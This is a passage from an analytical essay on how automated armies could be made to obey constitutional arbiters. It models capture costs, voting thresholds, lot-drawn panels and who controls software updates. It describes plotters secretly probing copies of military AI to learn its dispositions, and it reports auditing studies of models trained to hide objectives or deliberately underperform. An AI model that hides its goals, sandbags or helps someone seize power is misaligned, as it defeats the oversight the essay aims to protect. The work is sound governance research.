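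| Honduras, 2009 | No clear capture; a judge ordered the arrest | Before soldiers moved | The president lost office |
| Peru, 2019 | Institutions split | The commanders chose before the court ruled | The president stayed |
| Peru, 2022 | The president tried to close Congress | Before any force | The attempt failed in about two hours |
| Tunisia, 2021 | The court had never formed | Years before the emergency | The president kept power |

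All four attempts to capture the arbiter's membership worked, and both attempts to capture its message failed. But the cases were chosen because an arbiter mattered in them, so these counts aren't success rates and can't show how often plotters capture an arbiter. Suppose politicians in 100 countries would like a friendlier supreme court, but those in only ten countries try to get one, and eight of the ten attempts succeed. A historian who studied only the ten attempts would conclude that capture works 80% of the time, although it happened in 8% of the countries.

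The bias can also make captures look rarer than they are. If a government fills a court with allies over 15 years and never needs a controversial ruling from them, few people will call it a capture. To estimate the rate of capture, a researcher would need a list of countries and years chosen without regard to what happened in them, including all the years in which nothing happened.

The cases are better evidence of what is possible and how long it takes. The Honduran Congress, for example, replaced four judges in a single night. But the cases all involve human armies. Soviet and Turkish officers could compare a strange order with what they heard on the radio or from a colleague, so the two failures are weak evidence of how automated forces would handle a false message.

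### What a coup costs before and after hard-coding

A simple model helps separate the claim that plotters will change their target from the claim that coups will become easier. Its numbers are illustrative, and each represents everything a plot takes, including money, people, time and the risk of exposure.

Suppose coup plotters need 10 units of effort to win over enough soldiers. Capturing the supreme court takes 6, but with a human army they need another 5 to get soldiers to act on its ruling, which makes 11, so they choose the soldiers. If the country then automates its army and hard-codes obedience to the court, the ruling is enough by itself. The plotters switch to the court, and the effort needed for a coup falls from 10 to 6.

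Now suppose the difficulty of capturing the court is 15, while the soldiers remain at 10. Plotters facing a human army still target the soldiers. With hard-coded forces they must target the court, since only the court can direct the army, and the difficulty of a coup rises to 15. Hard-coding changes the plotters' target in both examples but makes the coup easier only in the first. In this model, it makes coups easier whenever the arbiter is easier to capture than the soldiers were.

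How hard it is to capture the soldiers or the court also depends on who is plotting. A colonel might face a difficulty of 10 in winning over the soldiers and 15 in capturing the court, while a president whose party controls the legislature might face a difficulty of only 3 with the court. Hard-coding deference to the court would make a coup harder for the colonel and much easier for the president. But a president whose automated army already obeys only him would need almost no effort to stage a coup, so even an easily captured arbiter would be an improvement.

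McMillan and Zoido (2004), in *How to Subvert Democracy*, studied the bribes that Vladimiro Montesinos, Peru's secret-police chief under President Alberto Fujimori, paid in the 1990s. He paid the owner of a television channel about 100 times what he paid a judge or a politician. One channel's bribe was five times the total he paid to all opposition politicians. McMillan and Zoido infer that the news media were the strongest check on the government.

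Designers can't simply copy those prices into the model. Montesinos worked for a government that already had the army's support, and he was not buying a ruling on who commanded it. Judges whose rulings moved an army could demand much larger bribes. Montesinos's bribes do suggest that an institution isn't expensive to corrupt just because it is a formal constitutional check. They also suggest that publicity helped protect Peruvian democracy, and publicity works by influencing people. A scandal would change an automated army's behaviour only if it led the arbiter to rule differently.

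### Adding a second and a third institution

Suppose the designers choose three institutions that cost 6, 7 and 9 to capture. If the forces need any two to agree, plotters have to spend at least 13. If they need all three, plotters have to spend 22. Winning over soldiers costs 10, so either rule would make a coup harder than it was with a human army.

These sums are right only if plotters have to capture each institution separately. Suppose the legislature takes 7 units of effort to capture and elects the judges. Plotters who control it might then capture the court with 1 more unit instead of 6. Capturing both would take 8, less than winning over the soldiers. Peru had this weakness in 2022, because its Congress elected the Constitutional Tribunal's judges.

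Plotters may also want to prevent a decision, as a president might when facing removal by the other institutions. The rule that makes an order hardest to obtain also makes it easy to block.

| Rule | Lowest cost of obtaining an order | Lowest cost of blocking one |
|---|---|---|
| One institution costing 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Any two of three | 13 | 13 |
| All three | 22 | 6 |

Under a unanimous rule, the president can pick whichever of the three is easiest to win over. The same trade-off limits split keys. Blocking is probably easier than the table suggests, because the plotters can keep the members from meeting without changing anyone's mind.

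The protection offered by a two-of-three rule depends heavily on the institutions being separate. Suppose each has a 0.2 chance of capture, and the capture of one has no effect on the others. The chance that all three fall is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.008. The chance that exactly two fall is 3 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.096, since there are three possible pairs. The rule therefore has a 0.104 chance of failing, about half the risk of a single arbiter.

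Now suppose each institution still has a 0.2 chance of capture, but there is a 0.1 chance that one party takes all three at once. A movement might do this by winning a landslide, as in Venezuela, though the takeover there took years. In the remaining nine cases out of ten, each institution must have a separate one-in-nine chance of capture, because 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/9 = 0.2. The chance of capture is then 0.131 under the two-of-three rule and 0.101 under the unanimous rule.

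Institutions can also fail to act when they should, because their members can't meet, can't agree or are afraid. Suppose each of three institutions independently has a 0.1 probability of failing this way. A two-of-three rule fails only if at least two of them do, which has a probability of 0.028. A unanimous rule fails if any one of them does, which has a probability of 0.271.

| Rule | Chance of capture, institutions independent | Chance of capture, one party may take all three | Chance of failing to act |
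|---|---|---|---|
| One institution | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Any two of three | 0.104 | 0.131 | 0.028 |
| All three | 0.008 | 0.101 | 0.271 |

In this model the two-of-three rule is better than a single arbiter in every column. The unanimous rule is much safer against capture than two of three if the institutions are independent, but it loses most of that advantage if one party can capture all three. In that case it lowers the chance of capture by only 0.03 and raises the chance of failing to act by 0.243. If occasions for both kinds of error arise equally often, designers should then prefer unanimity only if they think a captured decision is more than eight times as bad as a missing one. If the institutions are independent, the threshold is about two and a half times.

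The figures for failing to act are probably too optimistic, because they also assume that the institutions fail independently. Three institutions in the same capital can all lose electricity, or have soldiers outside, on the same night. Placing one in another city would reduce that risk, but would not help if one party won an election by a landslide.

### Starting force and stopping it

The forces don't need to use the same threshold for every decision. Designers could require approval from all three institutions before force is used against people inside the country, and let any one of them stop it. With the same illustrative numbers, a justified order to stop would fail only if all three failed to act, a chance of one in 1,000.

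A low threshold for stopping suits machines because they act quickly. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) warn in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* that AI could let a government complete an unlawful action before a court can forbid it. A rule that makes force slow to start and quick to stop would give judges more time to intervene.

The drawback is that plotters could misuse the power to stop operations. If each of the three institutions independently has a 0.2 chance of capture, the chance that plotters hold at least one is 0.488. They could then halt a lawful operation against their own armed supporters. A stop order from one institution could therefore expire after a day unless a second confirms it. The order should also leave the guards at parliament and the courts in place, since otherwise plotters would begin by ordering those guards to stand down.

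Transferring command needs its own threshold for agreement because it both stops one person's orders and starts another's. A low threshold could let a captured court install a usurper, but a high one could let it block a usurper's removal. Requiring two of three institutions to agree looks like the best compromise in the model, provided that none of them appoints another.

### Whom does the default state favour?

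Even a good rule will sometimes produce no decision, and the forces will then fall back on their default. As in Guinea-Bissau, a default of obeying the last undisputed commander would favour a sitting president, and a default of obeying nobody would favour whoever has armed people of their own.

Plotters might also cause inaction themselves. Davidson and colleagues point out that a head of state who can't take control of military AI systems might still be able to use a flawed command structure or hacking to stop them from intervening. An off-switch could end a coup by the automated forces, but if plotters press it, it could also clear the way for a coup by a police unit loyal to them.

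A caretaker default would give either side less to gain. The forces would keep defending the borders under the last undisputed commander, but they would refuse new operations against people inside the country and stay away from the legislature and the courts unless those bodies asked for protection. A president could try to evade these limits by presenting his opponents as a foreign threat, or by provoking a real one, as Yoon tried to do with North Korea. The caretaker period would also need an end date, perhaps with an election, as Peru requires when Congress is dissolved.

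For each power, designers could identify who would gain if the institutions issued no ruling, and choose the default that gives that person nothing. By that test, emergency powers should lapse and ordinary command should continue mid-term. Neither default works well when a president's term has expired and nobody has certified a successor. For that case, the law could name in advance a caretaker who may not run for the office.

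### Can an army keep its arbiter secret?

Deliberate ambiguity looks attractive in the cost model. Suppose each of the three institutions is equally likely to be the arbiter, and plotters don't know which one is. Capturing the least costly institution costs 6 but gives them only a one-in-three chance of controlling the arbiter. To be certain, they must capture all three at a cost of 22, as under a unanimous rule. Deadlock is less likely than under that rule because only one institution has to act.

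With human soldiers, some of this uncertainty exists without anyone planning it. Officers themselves may not know what they would do if parliament and the supreme court backed different presidents, so a plotter can't find out by asking. Asking is also dangerous, because an officer may report the conversation.

A trained AI system is different because it already has a disposition, some pattern in how it would respond, even if its designers never considered the question. *Law-Following AI* (2025) points out that AI agents are human-made and that people can choose their dispositions. A plotter with a copy of the system could describe a thousand crises to it, vary the details, and count how often it sides with the court. If the plotter ran the copy on an isolated computer and then deleted it, the copy could not warn anyone.

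Researchers already do something similar with commercial models. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 language models from American and Chinese developers on 20,664 requests each. In many of these requests, a user asked for help gaining power, taking it from someone else or reducing another party's power. The average refusal rate for such requests ranged from 1.0% to 35.1% across models. The models refused 13.8% of the time when the user wanted to take power from an individual and 41.3% of the time when the target was a whole society.

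The researchers also compared requests that differed only in the nationalities involved. On average, the models were more willing to help others take power from the United States than to help American users take power from others. The effect was small, with raw differences under two percentage points in the main comparison. It did not depend on whether the developer was American or Chinese, so it is unlikely that each company chose it. Martorell and colleagues warn that users who learn such patterns could exploit them.

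These were general-purpose assistants answering single messages with their reasoning switched off, so we can't use their refusal rates to predict how a military system would behave. But people outside the companies found small tendencies in these assistants by sending many requests, and an insider could do the same with a military system.

The public probably could not predict what a military version of Claude would do in a constitutional crisis. Anthropic has published a constitution for its Claude models that compares their right to refuse with that of a soldier who won't fire on peaceful protesters, but *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) points out that this document does not govern the version deployed to the military.

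Experiments on hidden objectives also suggest that access matters. In one, researchers gave a language model a hidden objective, trained the model not to reveal it, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong. Three teams succeeded, according to *AuditBench* (2026). Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that success relied heavily on samples of the training data and that the team without them failed. One experiment with four teams is weak evidence, but in another that *AuditBench* mentions, auditors who could only send requests and read the answers also failed to identify models that were deliberately underperforming.

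Ambiguity would therefore hinder the constitution's defenders more than the people best placed to plot a coup. Generals, suppliers and the president's staff could learn which institution to capture, and could then capture it for between 6 and 9 instead of 22. Opposition politicians, journalists and perhaps the judges themselves would not know which institution to protect. Davidson and colleagues note that plotters today have to work out which people would support them, and think future plotters may have to do the same with AI systems. They think militaries are more likely to deploy systems with no training on coups than systems trained to join one. It may then be unclear in advance what those systems would do, and a coup would be much less risky for anyone who could reliably find out.

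Careful testing makes the secret harder to keep. Davidson and colleagues' firmest advice on ambiguous cases is to search for as many as possible, including absurd ones, and test how the systems behave. The results would amount to a list of which institution the forces obey in which crisis, and coup plotters would have reason to steal it. But if the designers skipped the tests, they would be deploying an army without knowing how it would behave in a coup.

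Governments could make secret testing harder by keeping all copies on monitored computers. Forethought proposes comprehensive logs of how governments use AI, and automatic alerts to oversight bodies such as congressional committees. Thousands of simulated coups should then attract attention. But official testers would have a good excuse for running them, and the president may appoint those testers.

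### The ruling that honest judges would give

Davidson suggests that forces follow a predicted good-faith ruling. This is meant to keep the court's authority without depending on its current members. The system would use the facts of the dispute, the constitution and earlier judgments to predict how the judges would rule if they were trying to be reasonable. Packing the court would not directly help plotters, because the prediction would not depend on how the new judges intended to vote. The forces would also have an answer within seconds, even if soldiers had locked the judges out.

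O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, describe predicting how courts would rule as one way for an AI system to judge whether an action is legal. They also mention that the data are incomplete because judges often deliberately leave some of their reasoning out of their opinions. A forecaster can do without that reasoning if future cases resemble past ones, but disputes over who commands an army are rare and seldom resemble each other.

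"Good faith" is hard to define too, as Filan objected. Davidson replied that AI can work with fuzzy instructions, as people do. Davidson and colleagues concede that what a committee would say in good faith is less well defined than what it actually says. This may not matter in flagrant cases, since any sensible reading of "good faith" would exclude a court that claimed all the powers of government for itself.

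Closer cases are harder. Peru's Tribunal split 4–3 over whether Vizcarra had lawfully dissolved Congress, and nothing suggests that either side acted in bad faith. A system that gave him a 55% chance of winning would have had to treat that estimate as a ruling. In Venezuela, a system trained on the court's judgments since 2004 would have learned from judges who almost never ruled against the government. If its designers told it to ignore those judgments, they would be deciding which judges had been honest.

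The system's designers also have to decide whether the forces obey the judges or the system's prediction when the two disagree. If the forces obey the judges, packing the court works again. If they obey the prediction, the company or ministry that trained the system has become the arbiter, and plotters will target its training data. Davidson and colleagues see a similar danger in systems that follow the intentions of whoever wrote their instructions, because the writers might have intentions that nobody else can find in the text.

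A narrower use would avoid some of this. The forces would obey the court's actual ruling unless several systems, built separately by different suppliers, all predicted with near certainty that no honest court could have made it. They would then fall back on the caretaker default while the legislature or another court reviewed the ruling. This would stop a ruling that abolished parliament, but probably not the narrower rulings a captured court would prefer.

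### Panels drawn by lot

Designers can also create uncertainty that no test will remove by making part of the decision random. Under a public law, a panel drawn by lot from a large pool, such as all the country's senior judges, would decide disputes over command. A plotter could not identify the members by querying the forces before the draw, because they would not have been selected yet.

Suppose a panel of nine decides by majority. If it is a permanent court, plotters know who the nine members are and can spend years capturing five of them. If the members are instead drawn at random from a large pool, plotters who control a fifth of the pool have about a 2% chance of getting a majority on the panel. Controlling a third of the pool raises that chance to about 14%, and they need half the pool for an even chance.

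Drawing a new panel for each petition weakens the protection. Plotters who control a third of the pool and can bring five petitions have a 54% chance of getting at least one friendly panel. Later petitions about the same dispute should therefore go back to the first panel.

Venice chose its head of state, the doge, partly by lot from 1268 until the republic fell in 1797. Members of the Great Council, the assembly of the city's nobles, went through these steps:

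1. A draw picked 30 of them, and another draw reduced the 30 to 9.
2. The 9 elected 40, and a draw reduced the 40 to 12.
3. The 12 elected 25, and a draw reduced the 25 to 9.
4. The 9 elected 45, and a draw reduced the 45 to 11.
5. The 11 elected 41, who elected the doge with at least 25 votes.

A Venetian family that wanted to buy the election of the doge could not tell whom to bribe until the final 41 electors had been named, and the earlier rounds made it hard to control who they would be. The votes held between the lotteries let the nobles favor competent people instead of leaving every choice to chance.

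The precedent supports the idea only in part. The procedure took days, while automated forces may need an answer within hours, so a panel for a sudden crisis would have to come from a single draw. The pool was a closed nobility, and the draw did not protect anyone outside it. A draw is likewise useless if a ruling party has appointed every judge in the pool. A well-protected election also did not guarantee a loyal winner. The nobles elected Marino Faliero doge in 1354 and had him beheaded the next year for plotting to seize full power.

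Once drawn, the nine members are as easy to threaten as any other nine people, so they should decide quickly and perhaps from separate places. Plotters might instead try to control the draw or the list of eligible judges. To protect the draw, several institutions could each commit to a secret number in advance, and a public formula could combine the numbers once all were revealed. One honest participant would be enough to make the result unpredictable, but any participant could hold up the draw by refusing to reveal a number, so the rules would need a procedure for refusals. The list is harder to protect, since somebody has to remove judges who retire and add new ones.

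### Whoever can update the software

All these rules are written in software that someone will be able to change. In the cost model, plotters choose the route with the lowest cost. If capturing the three institutions together costs 22 but capturing the office that approves software updates costs 4, a coup costs 4. Whoever controls that office can replace the arbiter's name, shorten a deadline or alter the list of judges without any judge or legislator noticing.

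Davidson told Filan that security work at AI companies concentrates on preventing theft of a model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it behaves. To prevent coups, companies would also have to stop people from editing the weights without permission. He suggested checking the weights with a hash, a short string calculated from a file that changes if anything in the file does. After testing a system, its developers would record the hash, and the chips that run the system would regularly check that the weights still matched it. A copy of the weights would go to a secure facility, where auditors could examine it years later with better methods.

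A hash can show that nobody has changed the system since someone approved it, but not that the approved version was safe or that the person who approved it had the right to. A legitimate update also changes the hash, so somebody still has to configure the chips to accept the new one.

Davidson also suggested putting systems from two developers in each robot, one to control it and one that could shut it down. A bad update from one developer could not then turn the army against the government on its own, although it might switch much of the army off. The two systems would also have to be really separate. Davidson and colleagues warn that most military systems might share weaknesses if a single developer's AI had designed them.

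Who approves updates is a political question, and the US government and one of its suppliers have already fought over a version of it. In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose, the company insisted on limits, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk. Fried, writing for the Hudson Institute, a think tank, argues that the dispute was mainly about who has the authority to define, interpret and enforce moral limits, rather than about the limits themselves. A military may see a supplier that can withdraw support during a crisis as a weakness.

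That is a reasonable worry, and a company's executives are not an obvious choice to hold a veto over a country's army. But if the supplier can change nothing without the government's approval, as the White House now wants its contracts to ensure, control passes to the executive branch, whose head is the person best placed to attempt a self-coup.

Designers could apply the concurrence rule to the software itself. An update that changed whom the forces obey would need approval from two of the three institutions, as a change of commander would, and would then wait some weeks, during which any of them could object. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter ask whether Congress should approve individual government AI systems before deployment, and the same question arises for each later version.

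If an enemy finds a flaw that lets it take over drones, the army can't wait weeks for a committee to approve the repair. Designers could allow quick repairs to most of the software but keep the rule about whom to obey in a small separate component that checks signatures, counts approvals, and can't be altered remotely.

The separation can't be complete, because the small component could verify that two institutions had signed an order to stay out of parliament, but the trained model would still have to recognise the building and determine what counts as entering it. A quick repair could change how the model does this, by accident or on purpose. Independent testers would have to run each repaired version through the old crisis scenarios, if necessary after the army had installed it, and the forces would have to return to the previous version if the results changed.

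A component that nobody could alter would remove this target, but it would permanently bind the forces to institutions that plotters might capture later. In Venezuela, such forces would still obey the court that Chávez's movement packed in 2004, and even an honestly elected government would have no lawful way to release them.
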